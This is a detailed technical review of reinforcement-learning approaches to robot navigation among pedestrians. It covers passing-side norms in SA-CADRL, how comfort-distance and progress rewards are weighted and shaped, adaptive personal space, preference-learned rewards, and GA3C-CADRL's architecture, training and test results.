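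The trial is good evidence that a policy trained entirely in simulation can drive a vehicle among real pedestrians at walking speed. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the norm penalty. Chen and colleagues report that the vehicle "generally respected social norms", but they don't report how often it passed on the right. They also did not test plain CADRL, ORCA or SA-CADRL without the penalty in the same corridors, and they did not ask the pedestrians what they thought.

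Even a count would need such a baseline, because people who keep right will steer most encounters to the right without any help from the robot. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, observed this in a laboratory hallway 2 m wide, where 45 people repeatedly walked past an oncoming robot. Two of the robot's five controllers gave no sign of a preferred side. With these, the person and the robot still passed on the conventional side in 76 and 81 per cent of encounters. A robot with no side rule might therefore have passed most people in the Stata Center on the conventional side too.

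### Who chooses the side

Michael Everett, one of SA-CADRL's developers, told MIT News that the robot should follow "the same rules as everyone else". The policy learned a good deal about how to do this, such as when to start moving over and when a detour isn't worth it. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, a 2023 guide, says that neither passing side is better in itself, and that the way to prevent conflicts is to identify the local norm and follow it. SA-CADRL does only the second of these, because its designers chose the side and the robot has no way of finding out that people around it use the other one.

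The local norm varies. *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density* reports that pedestrians in Japanese corridors keep left and seem to overtake on the right. In *Analysis of Social Robotic Navigation approaches*, Ferreira, Júnior and colleagues (2020) criticise SA-CADRL because someone has to enter the norms by hand and change them for each region, which isn't necessary for a policy trained on recordings of pedestrians. This objection is minor for passing side, because there are only two options and the task is symmetrical. Mirroring both the inputs and the chosen velocity of a right-handed policy should produce a left-handed one without retraining.

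A more serious problem is that people follow the norm less strictly than SA-CADRL's training partners. In a corridor experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, described in *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality*, 81 per cent of participants avoided each other on the right. SA-CADRL agents ended up passing on the right in 98 per cent of two-agent cases, so late in training they probably had little practice with a partner who steps the other way. Mirrored runs do not provide that practice, because mirroring flips both agents and they still agree on a side.

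Later systems get the passing side from other sources. In *NavG* (2025), a human operator drives the robot during an imitation phase and passes people on the right, as is common in China, and the policy learns this preference. *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) gives a vision-language model a written instruction to move to the right when passing someone. The operator can reword this instruction for a country where people walk on the left. Both methods are easier to adapt than a trained-in penalty, but a person still supplies the rule.

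Penalties are still in use. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) start from a trained policy that ignores side rules and subtract 0.25 from the reward whenever the robot is on the wrong side of the pedestrians, as much as they subtract for a collision. Their policy generates each action from random noise, and the further training changes only the choice of noise, so the robot selects among actions the original policy could already produce. In a simulated corridor with five ORCA pedestrians, the robot learned either a keep-left or a keep-right rule without a marked loss in success rate.

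A rival method, which learns corrections to the original policy's actions, took longer and longer to reach the goal under the keep-right rule. A strong side penalty can therefore interfere with the robot's main task. Nagahisa and colleagues also trained on a physical robot, but with virtual pedestrians. They judged how well the robot followed the rule from sample trajectories and did not count violations.

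### Whether people care which side the robot takes

The hallway study by Goyal and colleagues offers some evidence on this, although its controllers plan ahead with a model and do not use reinforcement learning. One controller signalled a randomly assigned passing side early, so it went against the convention about half the time. Another tracked the person and took the side they seemed less likely to choose.

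Signalling a passing side helped even when the side was random. With the random-side controller, the robot and the person were on course for a comfortable pass 1.22 s before their closest approach, compared with 0.28 s for a controller that only avoided collisions. The adaptive controller did about as well, at 1.16 s. But on a nine-point scale, people rated the adaptive robot more competent than the random-side robot (5.66 against 5.05) and less discomforting (2.30 against 2.95). Some said the random-side robot did not adapt to how they walked.

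This suggests that a side rule helps partly because the robot commits early, whichever side it takes, and that people also want the robot to respond to them. SA-CADRL's penalty encourages early commitment because the passing region begins 4 m ahead. Goyal and colleagues did not include a robot that always kept to the conventional side, so it is harder to say how people would rate one. Their robot also moved at only 0.33 m/s, about a quarter of the speed of the vehicle in the Stata Center, which gave people more time to sort out an awkward encounter by themselves.

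## Comfort distance and progress in the reward

The penalty for coming within a comfort distance of a person mainly determines how much room the robot leaves and how long it will wait for that room. A side penalty only affects which side it passes on. Many systems also reward the robot for getting closer to its goal, which encourages it to leave less room and wait less. Designers usually set the size of both the comfort penalty and the progress reward by hand, and small changes can reverse what the robot does.

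### What a close pass costs

The standard penalty is −0.1 + d/2 for gaps d below 0.2 m, so one step at 0.1 m reduces the reward by 0.05. Suppose a robot is 8 s from its goal and can pass someone at that distance now or wait a second for the person to move away. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, arriving after 8 s is worth 0.430 and arriving after 9 s is worth 0.387. Waiting loses 0.043, which is less than the 0.05 penalty, so the robot waits. If the person took more than about 1.2 s to move away, the robot would pass immediately.

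This calculation assumes that the close pass lasts a single step. The program applies the penalty at every step, so the same pass receives a larger total penalty if the steps are shorter. In the table, the discount stays at 0.9 per second and only the step length changes.

| Step length | Cost of one second at 0.1 m | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.05 | 1.2 s |
| 0.25 s | 0.19 | 5.6 s |
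| 0.1 s | 0.48 | none |

With steps of 0.1 s, spending one second at 0.1 m from a pedestrian lowers the robot's return more than any delay would, since even never reaching the goal loses only 0.43. If the robot could not avoid two seconds at that distance, it would lose about 0.91, and colliding at once for −0.25 would score higher than spending the two seconds there and then arriving. Shortening the step to get smoother motion, without adjusting the reward, can therefore make the robot behave very differently.

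The remedy is to multiply the penalty by the step length, as *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) does. A second at 0.1 m then reduces the reward by about 0.05, however many steps it contains. But *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) still uses the unscaled penalty, with a discount of 0.99 per step. If the robot's current configuration has a value of 0.8, a single step at 0.1 m then reduces the return as much as six steps of delay.

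The penalty also shrinks to zero at 0.2 m. Zhou and colleagues count any approach within 0.5 m as discomfort when they test their policies, but their reward has no penalty between 0.2 and 0.5 m. Leaving that extra room therefore doesn't increase the policy's reward unless it lowers the risk of a collision or a closer pass later.

### Paying for progress

A robot that only receives a reward on arrival learns little until it starts arriving. A progress reward gives it feedback at every step:

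r_prog = w · (d_before − d_after)

where d_before and d_after are the distances to the goal before and after the step, and w is a weight. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* sets w to 0.03. If it measures distance in metres, a robot driving at 1 m/s earns 0.0075 per step of 0.25 s.

Before discounting, the progress rewards over an 8 m trip add up to 0.24 whatever route the robot takes, because it loses reward when it moves away from the goal and earns it back when it returns. Discounting makes early rewards worth more than late ones, which gives the robot a new reason to hurry.

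In the example above, waiting for a second now delays every progress reward as well as the arrival reward. With w at 0.03, waiting reduces the return by 0.059, about 0.016 more than before. A second at 0.1 m still reduces it by about 0.05 under the scaled penalty, so the robot that used to wait now passes too close.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add such a term without changing the best policy. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and pays for each change in potential:

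F = γ · Φ(after) − Φ(before)

This works because most of the potentials cancel when the discounted shaping rewards are added up over a whole trip. Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero in every state where a run can end, the total depends only on where the robot started. All policies then receive the same bonus from a given start, so their ranking stays the same.

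For progress, the natural potential is minus w times the distance to the goal, which gives F = w · (d_before − γ · d_after). This differs from the usual formula only by the factor γ. With w at 0.03 and one-second steps, a robot that stands still 8 m from its goal receives 0.03 × (8 − 0.9 × 8), or 0.024. This reward exactly makes up for the progress rewards the robot has postponed. The loss from waiting is therefore 0.043 again, and the robot chooses to wait.

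The usual formula equals the potential-based one minus w · (1 − γ) · d_after, which is an implicit penalty at each step, proportional to the remaining distance. The penalty is small when γ is close to 1. At 8 m, with w at 0.03 and γ at 0.99 per step, it is 0.0024. It matters in close decisions such as the one above, and it grows with w.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. They trace some well-known failures of added rewards to such terms. A robot rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away could earn reward indefinitely by driving back and forth.

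Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, rule this out by rewarding the robot 0.1 per metre towards the goal and penalising it 0.2 per metre away from it. Their printed definition has the sign reversed, but the text makes the intention clear. Driving back and forth now loses reward, but so does backing up to let someone through. Backing up half a metre and returning loses a net 0.05, which is small next to the reward of 4 for arriving.

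### Dense rewards and local optima

Ng and colleagues' result concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. Everett and colleagues warn that a reward with feedback at every step makes learning easier, but that balancing closeness to the goal against closeness to people can create unexpected local optima. These are behaviours that score better than any small variation on them but worse than some quite different behaviour.

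Suppose a row of people stands between the robot and its goal. The robot drives up to the edge of their comfort distance. Moving forward brings a penalty, and moving sideways or back loses progress. Standing still therefore earns more reward than any small movement, even though a detour around the row would earn the arrival reward. A training algorithm that improves the policy in small steps may never find the detour.

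Everett and colleagues therefore mostly used a sparse reward, which is zero at most steps, and relied on discounting to encourage speed. The drawback was that their network first had to imitate an existing solution.

Flögel and colleagues wanted to avoid that imitation phase because it can pass on the expert's habits. Their reward already included progress, and they added a penalty for moving at a different speed from other people. They trained the policy 15 times from different random starting points, and all 15 policies learned the task. Without the speed penalty, only one did, even after up to 10 million steps. This is a good argument for dense rewards, though it also suggests that a progress reward alone may not make training reliable.

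### What happens when researchers change the weights

Most papers report one set of reward weights, which makes it hard to tell how much a result depends on them. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) instead varies the weight of a penalty based on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep around themselves. With the penalty, the robot passed at a greater distance, gave way earlier and spent less time within 0.45 m of people. An intermediate weight worked best, improving these results without giving up too much efficiency.

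The same experiments compared a circular zone around each person with one that depends on the direction the person is facing. The directional zone is more realistic, as Helbing and Molnár's model suggests, but the circular one gave better results on both navigation and social measures, with both policies tested. The paper's explanation is that a directional penalty changes sharply when a pedestrian turns, which makes it harder to learn from.

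Adding a term to the reward can also shift the balance between the others. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes in the curvature of the robot's path and tested the policies on 500 scenarios for each of ten random seeds. In crowds of 20, the collision rate fell from 12.9 to 9.8 per cent and the average time from 17.2 to 13.4 s, but the rate of approaches within 0.5 m rose from 7.6 to 9.0 per cent. The effect on comfort depended on the size of the crowd, since with five pedestrians the penalty reduced both collisions and close approaches.

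Some designers prefer to directly reward the behaviour they want. DRL-VO, for example, rewards headings that avoid predicted collisions. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) combines a progress reward with a reward for yielding when a pedestrian crosses the robot's path. It also bases the collision penalty on how much the robot was to blame, with the largest penalty when the robot could see the pedestrian ahead and should have stopped but kept going, and smaller penalties for other contacts. Kabir and Mysorewala warn that putting too much weight on social terms can limit a policy to one style of navigation.

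### More room for pedestrians who are hard to predict

A person who wanders about needs more room than one who walks steadily, but a fixed comfort distance is the same for both. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) makes the distance depend on how far each pedestrian departs from ORCA, the rule that controlled the simulated pedestrians in training. It makes three changes to SARL, the Lausanne group's network that processes all pedestrians together.

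1. They added noise to the simulated pedestrians. Each one has a deviation ρ and walks at (1 − ρ) times its ORCA velocity plus ρ times a random velocity. At first every ρ was zero. The maximum then rose by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes, to 0.5 by the end of training.
2. They trained a separate network to estimate ρ from a pedestrian's recent speed and acceleration. With 20 observations, which cover about 5 s, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.1.
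3. They set the comfort distance to 0.2 m + ρ · 1 m. A perfectly regular pedestrian gets 0.2 m, and one with a ρ of 0.5 gets 0.7 m.

The penalty is 0.125 per metre of intrusion at each 0.25 s step, which is the standard slope multiplied by the step length. The robot receives no penalty for passing 0.4 m from a regular pedestrian, but passing at the same distance from someone with a ρ of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.0375 per step, or about 0.15 per second.

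Pohland and colleagues first ran 500 trials with increasingly noisy ORCA pedestrians. All the policies performed about equally well while the maximum deviation stayed below 0.3. Above that, success rates fell considerably for ORCA, SARL and the versions with only the first one or two changes, but much less for the full policy.

They also tested whether a better fixed distance would work as well as an adaptive one. A SARL policy with no comfort distance often collided, and policies with more than 0.1 m often ran out of time. At 0.1 m, SARL did well until the pedestrians became too erratic. The adaptive policy did best at every noise level. But the fixed-distance policies were apparently standard SARL, without the noisy training, so the policies differed in training as well as in comfort distance.

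Real people do not move with random noise, so Pohland and colleagues ran a second test in 100 scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians. Each pedestrian followed ORCA, CADRL or a straight line, with random settings. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Policy | Success rate | Total collisions | Time in personal space | Same, hardest 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 74% | 153 | 17.0% | 47.6% |
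| + noisy training | 85% | 39 | 13.5% | 38.5% |
| + estimate of ρ | 75% | 84 | 13.1% | 38.2% |
| + adaptive distance | 87% | 28 | 10.8% | 31.3% |

The full policy had 82 per cent fewer collisions than SARL and took about as long to reach the goal. Noisy training alone cut collisions by 75 per cent. Telling the network how erratic each pedestrian was then worsened the results, perhaps because it learned patterns peculiar to noisy ORCA. Adding the adaptive distance reversed this. The full policy succeeded in only two more runs out of 100 than noisy training alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence for the adaptive distance is that it clearly improved comfort in the hardest runs.

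Pohland and colleagues tested SARL and the full policy on a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a single forward-facing camera. The two policies behaved similarly when a person crossed, passed or was overtaken, but the full policy kept a larger distance when a person stood still or stopped. The researchers report these observations without counts or measured distances. They did not test more erratic walking because the camera's narrow view and slow image processing limited how fast the robot could react.

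The network counts someone standing still as unpredictable because the ORCA pedestrians in training were always moving. It measures how much a person's behavior differs from that of the simulated pedestrians. This is useful for a robot trained with them, but a person can differ from them and still be easy to predict. Pohland and colleagues add that keeping a larger distance helps little in tight spaces, where slowing down might work better.

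### A personal space the robot has to infer

Flögel and colleagues object to any distance that the designer fixes in advance, arguing that people differ in how much space they want and show it in how they move. They gave each simulated person a personal space of 0 to 0.8 m, which the robot cannot see. The pedestrians follow a version of ORCA that respects everyone's personal space, including their own. The robot observes how people move relative to it over the last 3 s and loses reward when it intrudes on their personal space.

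The penalty for an intrusion is 1.1 per step, however deep the intrusion. Flögel and colleagues found that this worked better than a graded penalty. The program averages the penalties over everyone within a certain radius of the robot. With equal weights, the penalty for intruding on one person is 1.1 per step if nobody else is within the radius, but only 0.22 if four others are. The robot therefore has less incentive to keep its distance from a person in a group, although the person may mind just as much.

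For comparison, they trained policies with a fixed comfort distance of 0.2 m, with and without the 3 s history. The table gives results for 100 episodes in which eight agents crossed a circle and each person had a different personal space. The path ratio is the robot's path length divided by the ideal length.

| Policy | Collisions | Timeouts | Intrusions | Path ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance, no history | 2 | 2 | 197 | 1.25 |
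| Fixed distance, 3 s history | 2 | 0 | 632 | 1.11 |
| Hidden personal space, 3 s history | 0 | 0 | 34 | 1.14 |

The drop in intrusions is large, but the comparison favors the new policy. People wanted 0.4 m on average, and the other policies had learned to leave 0.2 m. Even a robot that always kept 0.2 m away would have intruded on many people. Comparing the new policy with one that used a fixed distance of 0.4 or 0.8 m would have better tested whether inferring each person's space is worthwhile.

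Flögel and colleagues ran a passing scene twice, which gives better evidence that the robot adapts. The robot gave the oncoming people more room when they wanted 0.8 m, and drove much like the fixed-distance robot when they wanted none. This is a single scene, but it shows the behaviour the method is meant to produce.

The robot can infer people's preferences only if they act on them. Flögel and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot adapt to people who do not cooperate or interact. They did not test with an invisible robot, because they want the robot to become part of the group. They evaluated the robot only in simulation, where people know one another's personal spaces, which real people have to guess.

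### Learning the reward from human comparisons

Distance is only one thing people notice about a robot. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) gives the example of a robot that keeps turning 180 degrees to avoid people. Such a robot can score well on the standard reward and still be unpleasant to walk near. The paper's method, FAPL, replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from people's judgements.

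Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons between pairs of simulated trajectories, each about 15 s long, and said which they preferred or that they had no preference. A neural network R assigns a reward to every step, and training adjusts it until its totals agree with these choices. In its standard form, the model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(ΣR_A) / (exp(ΣR_A) + exp(ΣR_B))

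where ΣR_A and ΣR_B are the total rewards of the two trajectories. If A's total is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. If it is higher by 3, the figure is 95 per cent.

An untrained robot mostly wanders, so comparing its trajectories provides little information. Wang and colleagues therefore steered the robot through 500 demonstrations by keyboard and had it explore for 3,000 episodes with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The program then picked the pairs of trajectories for which the reward network's predictions were least certain. Whenever the network changed, the program recalculated the rewards of all stored experience so that the policy did not learn from outdated ones.

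The tests of FAPL used 500 scenarios for each crowd size, with ORCA pedestrians who ignored the robot. The robot had a 90-degree field of view and was not given the pedestrians' walking speeds. The table gives the percentage of time that each policy spent within 0.3 m of someone. APL is FAPL without the demonstrations and the exploration phase.

| Policy | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|
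| CADRL | 20.3 | 25.8 | 43.5 |
| SARL | 13.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| APL | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| FAPL | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

With 15 people, FAPL also reached its goal sooner than SARL, in 34.1 s against 38.7 s. These times may not be fully reliable, because Wang and colleagues set a 40 s limit for that crowd size but report an average of 41.3 s for CADRL.

APL's results suggest that most of the improvement does not depend on the demonstrations. It is less clear how much comes from the learned reward. CADRL and SARL used the standard penalty, which stops at 0.2 m and so gave them little incentive to avoid gaps between 0.2 and 0.3 m. They also used a different training algorithm from FAPL. Training a policy with FAPL's algorithm and a hand-written penalty that extends to 0.3 m would have separated these effects.

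Wang and colleagues then asked ten people, aged about 22 on average, to walk in an open space with a robot running SARL, APL or FAPL, without telling them which. After each of the 18 tests, participants rated comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL higher on both. The others saw little difference in comfort. In interviews, participants praised FAPL for turning aside early and complained that SARL kept stopping suddenly.

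Some of that stopping may have come from the experimental setup. To protect the hardware, Wang and colleagues made the robot stop whenever a policy's command required a turn of more than 90 degrees. In simulation, the robot could immediately move in any direction, so sharp turns didn't delay it. People may therefore have judged SARL partly on the effects of a safety rule that was absent from its training.

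In another study, *RLSLM* (2025), people met agents in virtual reality and rated their own comfort from 1 to 5. They preferred an agent trained by reinforcement learning to one steered by n-Body, the geometric method behind ORCA, whether one person or several were present. The trained agent also got higher ratings with several people than with one, while COMPANION, an older planner with social rules, did not. Because the ratings compare whole navigation methods, they don't show how heavily to weigh comfort against progress. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same policy with several weights and ask people to walk past each version.

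## GA3C-CADRL: one policy for any number of people

Everett and colleagues introduced GA3C-CADRL in 2018 and added further tests in 2021. Its network outputs an action directly, so it does not need the one-second guess about people's motion that CADRL and SA-CADRL use. It also replaces SA-CADRL's three inputs for neighbours with a recurrent network that accepts any number of people. GA3C, the training algorithm, is a version of A3C that divides the work between a computer's main processor and its graphics card.

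### From the current configuration straight to an action

The network chooses from a short list of actions, each combining a speed with a turn of up to 30 degrees. Everett and colleagues count 11 actions, but their list (six headings at the preferred speed, three at half speed and three at zero speed) adds up to 12. Five evenly spaced headings at the preferred speed would bring the total to 11 and include straight ahead, which six evenly spaced headings would not.

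The policy assigns each action a probability. In training, the program draws actions at random according to these probabilities, so the agents also try unlikely ones. After training, the robot always takes the most probable action. A decision takes 0.4 to 0.5 ms, about a twentieth of the time SA-CADRL needs, because the program does not evaluate a batch of possible futures.

The network also estimates the value V of the current configuration, which training uses to judge the chosen action. The program adds up the discounted rewards over the next few steps and the estimated value of the configuration reached at the end. This gives an estimate R of how well things went. Training then reduces (R − V)² to make the value estimates more accurate, and increases

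log π(u | s) · (R − V) + β · H

where π(u | s) is the probability the network gave to the action u, H is the entropy of the action probabilities and β is a small constant. Suppose V was 0.70, the robot slowed down, and R came out at 0.78. The difference is positive, so training makes slowing down more probable in similar configurations. If R had been 0.60, slowing down would have become less probable. The entropy is highest when all actions are equally probable, so the last term discourages the network from settling on one action too early.

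Everett and colleagues write that the method does not assume that other agents follow any particular behaviour model. This is true of the program on the robot, which contains no rule for how people move. But R comes from simulated encounters, so the policy still depends on how the simulated agents behaved during training.

### Reading three people one at a time

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. The sequence usually unfolds over time, like the words of a sentence, but in GA3C-CADRL it is the list of people around the robot at one moment. Suppose person A is 6 m away, B is 3 m away and C is 1.2 m away.

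1. The program describes each person by seven numbers: two coordinates of position, two of velocity, the radius, the distance to the robot and the sum of the two radii.
2. It starts with an empty summary, in which every number is zero, and feeds in A, the farthest person. The LSTM produces a summary of 64 numbers.
3. It feeds in B together with the summary of A. The new summary has the same length but covers both people.
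4. It does the same with C, the nearest person.
5. It joins the final 64 numbers to four about the robot: distance to the goal, preferred speed, heading and radius. Two layers of 256 units then turn these 68 numbers into the action probabilities and the value.

A fourth person would require one more pass through the LSTM, but the summary would still have 64 numbers.

Behind the summary is an internal memory, also of 64 numbers, which the LSTM updates at each pass:

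new memory = f · old memory + i · candidate

The candidate is calculated from the new person and the previous summary. The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i controls how much of the candidate enters. Both lie between 0 and 1. For example, using invented figures, if f is always 0.9 and A, B and C in turn add 0.15, −0.16 and 0.48 to one memory number, their final contributions are 0.12, −0.14 and 0.48. Everett and colleagues put the nearest person last because the LSTM is most likely to forget what it read first.

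They also examined the input gate of a trained network in a scene with seven agents. The gate let in more information about the nearest neighbour when that neighbour was heading towards the robot than when it was heading away, and the same was true in most of the random scenes they tried. The network had apparently learned that approaching agents matter more, although the gate alone does not show how this affected the robot's actions.

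### Does the order matter?

An LSTM's output depends on the order in which it receives the neighbours, unlike the output of SA-CADRL's max-pooling layer. Everett and colleagues therefore trained the network five times with each of three orderings: nearest last, nearest first, and by time to collision at current velocities. The results were similar for the first million episodes, which had two to four agents. When training moved to groups of up to ten, the average reward fell substantially with nearest first, dipped slightly with the time-to-collision order, and hardly changed with nearest last. All three orderings finished with similar rewards, with nearest last slightly ahead.

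The order therefore affects how well the network handles a sudden increase in neighbours more than it affects what the network finally learns. Even the advantage during the transition may vary between experiments, because in 2018 the reward with the nearest neighbour placed last dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 at the same point.

A network can accept a varying number of neighbours without depending on their order. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) does this by max pooling over the agents present. Attention, which many later crowd-navigation systems use, is another option. *Long Short-Term Memory for Spatial Encoding in Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2022) compares an LSTM with an occupancy map, a grid that records where the neighbours are. The policy with the map learned faster on average, but the one with the LSTM reached a higher maximum reward.

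The LSTM in GA3C-CADRL resets at every decision. *Where to go next* (Brito, Everett and colleagues, 2021) points out that this loses the connection between successive observations. The robot therefore cannot tell whether a person has been slowing down for the last two seconds or walking steadily. Brito and colleagues' network carries the summary over from one decision to the next.

### Training in two phases

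The network first imitates an existing CADRL solution, which takes less than five minutes. It learns to reproduce CADRL's values and to pick whichever of its own actions is closest to CADRL's choice. At the end of this stage, agents earn an average reward of 0.15 per episode, out of a possible 1.

Reinforcement learning then starts with two to four agents per episode, with radii of 0.2 to 0.8 m and preferred speeds of 0.5 to 2 m/s. Some agents stand still, some don't cooperate, and the rest run the current policy. Only experience from the agents running the policy goes into training. Neither paper gives the proportions of the three groups, which determine how often the policy encounters agents that don't make room.

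The average reward reaches 0.90 after about 1.5 million episodes. The second phase, with two to ten agents, raises it to 0.93 after 1.9 million episodes in total. The average stays below 1 partly because agents still pick actions at random in training and sometimes collide. SA-CADRL could not have trained on the same second phase with every agent included in its input, because its training failed to converge with more than about six agents.

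Every training episode includes at least one other agent, so the policy can fail when the robot is alone. *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseini Semnani, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that an agent with no neighbours wanders around its starting point instead of driving to its goal. To avoid this, the paper's method switches to a simple force-based rule when nobody is nearby.

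### Tests with two to ten agents

Everett and colleagues compared SA-CADRL with the policies from each training phase on 500 random cases for each group size. All agents in a case ran the same policy, and the case counted as a failure if any agent collided or got stuck. The table gives the percentage of failed cases, with the percentage of collisions in brackets, and the average extra time to goal.

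| Agents | SA-CADRL, failures | GA3C-CADRL after phase 1, failures | GA3C-CADRL after phase 2, failures | SA-CADRL, extra time | GA3C-CADRL after phase 2, extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.28 s | 0.26 s |
| 3 | 0.2 (0.0) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.35 s | 0.38 s |
| 4 | 2.0 (0.0) | 1.8 (0.6) | 1.0 (0.8) | 0.63 s | 0.55 s |
| 5 | 2.8 (0.0) | 2.4 (1.8) | 1.2 (1.0) | 0.68 s | 0.73 s |
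| 6 | 9.4 (1.6) | 3.4 (2.8) | 1.8 (0.8) | 0.91 s | 0.87 s |
| 8 | 15.2 (1.6) | 7.8 (5.8) | 4.2 (3.2) | 1.53 s | 1.12 s |
| 10 | 20.8 (6.6) | 11.0 (8.6) | 4.0 (2.4) | 1.33 s | 1.24 s |

After the second phase, GA3C-CADRL succeeded in more than 95 per cent of cases at every group size, while SA-CADRL fell below 80 per cent with ten agents. In the 2018 figures for up to four agents, the final GA3C-CADRL policy was slower than SA-CADRL only with three agents and never failed more often. These results hardly support the statement in both papers that GA3C-CADRL was slightly worse at those group sizes.

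Most of the improvement comes from agents no longer getting stuck. With four, five or eight agents, the final policy collided more often than SA-CADRL. The differences were only four to eight cases out of 500, but a collision is worse than a delay for a robot among people.

The 2018 paper gives the arena as 4 m square for up to eight agents and 6 m square for ten, while the 2021 paper gives 8 m and 12 m. The larger sizes are more plausible, because eight agents would cover over 40 per cent of a 4 m square if they were as big as those in training. Either way, the ten agents had more room each than the eight, which probably explains why they did not fail more often.

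Hosseini Semnani and colleagues kept the arena at 8 m square and ran 50 cases for each group size. GA3C-CADRL failed in 20 per cent of cases with eight agents and 40 per cent with ten. The 95 per cent success rate therefore depends on the available space and how the test cases are drawn, as well as the number of agents.

The 2021 paper also compares GA3C-CADRL with ORCA and with a policy that reads laser scans directly. In 100 cases with four agents of 0.5 m radius, ORCA failed in 12 per cent and GA3C-CADRL in 1 per cent.

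### Where the gain came from

GA3C-CADRL differs from SA-CADRL in several ways, so Everett and colleagues trained versions with only some of the changes. One version learned actions directly but kept SA-CADRL's network, which takes in at most three neighbours, and trained with at most four agents. It did somewhat worse than SA-CADRL in small groups and much better in groups of six to ten. They attribute this to SA-CADRL's assumption that neighbours move at constant velocity, which suits small groups better than large ones.

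This comparison is not entirely like for like, because the SA-CADRL policy was the one from the vehicle trial. It had been trained with noise in the agents' positions, which made it slightly worse in simulation, and it had also learned to keep to one side.

Replacing the three places for neighbours with an LSTM slightly improved performance with six and eight agents. It also helped when there were fewer than three neighbours, possibly because the program no longer had to fill empty places with copies. The second training phase brought another large gain. After it, the version that read only the three nearest neighbours did about as well in large groups as the LSTM version, which read all of them. Versions with more places performed no better, and sometimes worse.

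So the ability to handle any number of people contributed little to the success rate. Learning actions directly and training in larger groups mattered more. The table suggests that the first change reduced the number of stuck agents and the second reduced collisions. With ten agents, the share of cases with a stuck agent fell from 14.2 per cent for SA-CADRL to 2.4 per cent for GA3C-CADRL after phase 1, while collisions rose from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent. Phase 2, which added the larger groups, then cut collisions to 2.4 per cent. Collisions probably rose at first because SA-CADRL checks each candidate velocity for collisions, whereas GA3C-CADRL has to learn to avoid them from experience.

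### Forty copies of one policy

Everett and colleagues also tested groups larger than any in training. In ten random trials with 20 agents, every agent arrived. In ten trials with 40 agents, 395 of the 400 agents arrived, four collided and one got stuck. Almost 99 per cent of the agents in the larger groups succeeded, but the earlier tests counted a whole case as failed if one agent failed. By that standard, at least one of the ten 40-agent trials failed, and probably two or three.

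All 40 agents ran the same policy, so, as in the CADRL tests, the result measures coordination among copies and not with people.

Brito and colleagues tested GA3C-CADRL among agents with more varied behaviour. About 80 per cent of the other agents cooperated to varying degrees, and the rest moved in straight lines, waves or circles without reacting. The robot also had realistic limits on acceleration. It collided in 17 per cent of runs with six agents, 23 per cent with eight and 29 per cent with ten. When they retrained the policy with the acceleration limits, these figures fell to 6, 10 and 13 per cent. The simplified vehicle in the original training therefore accounted for many of the collisions, but a substantial number remained after retraining.

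### Flying robots and a walk-through with six pedestrians

In the first hardware demonstration, Everett and colleagues flew four multirotors about 1 m above the ground at a preferred speed of 0.5 m/s. A motion-capture system supplied every aircraft's position and velocity. As in the simulations, each agent ran its own copy of the policy, here choosing an action ten times a second. The aircraft swapped places in two parallel pairs, then through a common centre, where they circled one another as if on a roundabout. The policy worked despite small differences between the aircraft and dynamics more complicated than those in training.

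In the second demonstration, a ground robot drove at a nominal 1.2 m/s, the same speed as in the SA-CADRL trial. *Robot designed for socially acceptable navigation* (Everett, 2017) had described the hardware and software of an earlier robot and proposed a smaller, cheaper successor. The sensors in the GA3C-CADRL demonstration, a 2D laser scanner and three cameras, cost less than $1,000. The program grouped the laser readings into objects, estimated their velocities and used the camera images to identify the pedestrians.

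The 2021 paper describes a sequence in which six pedestrians were between the robot and a goal about 6 m away. At first three stood still and three moved, cooperating to different degrees. Nobody had assigned these roles, and they changed along the way. The robot reached its goal without a collision.

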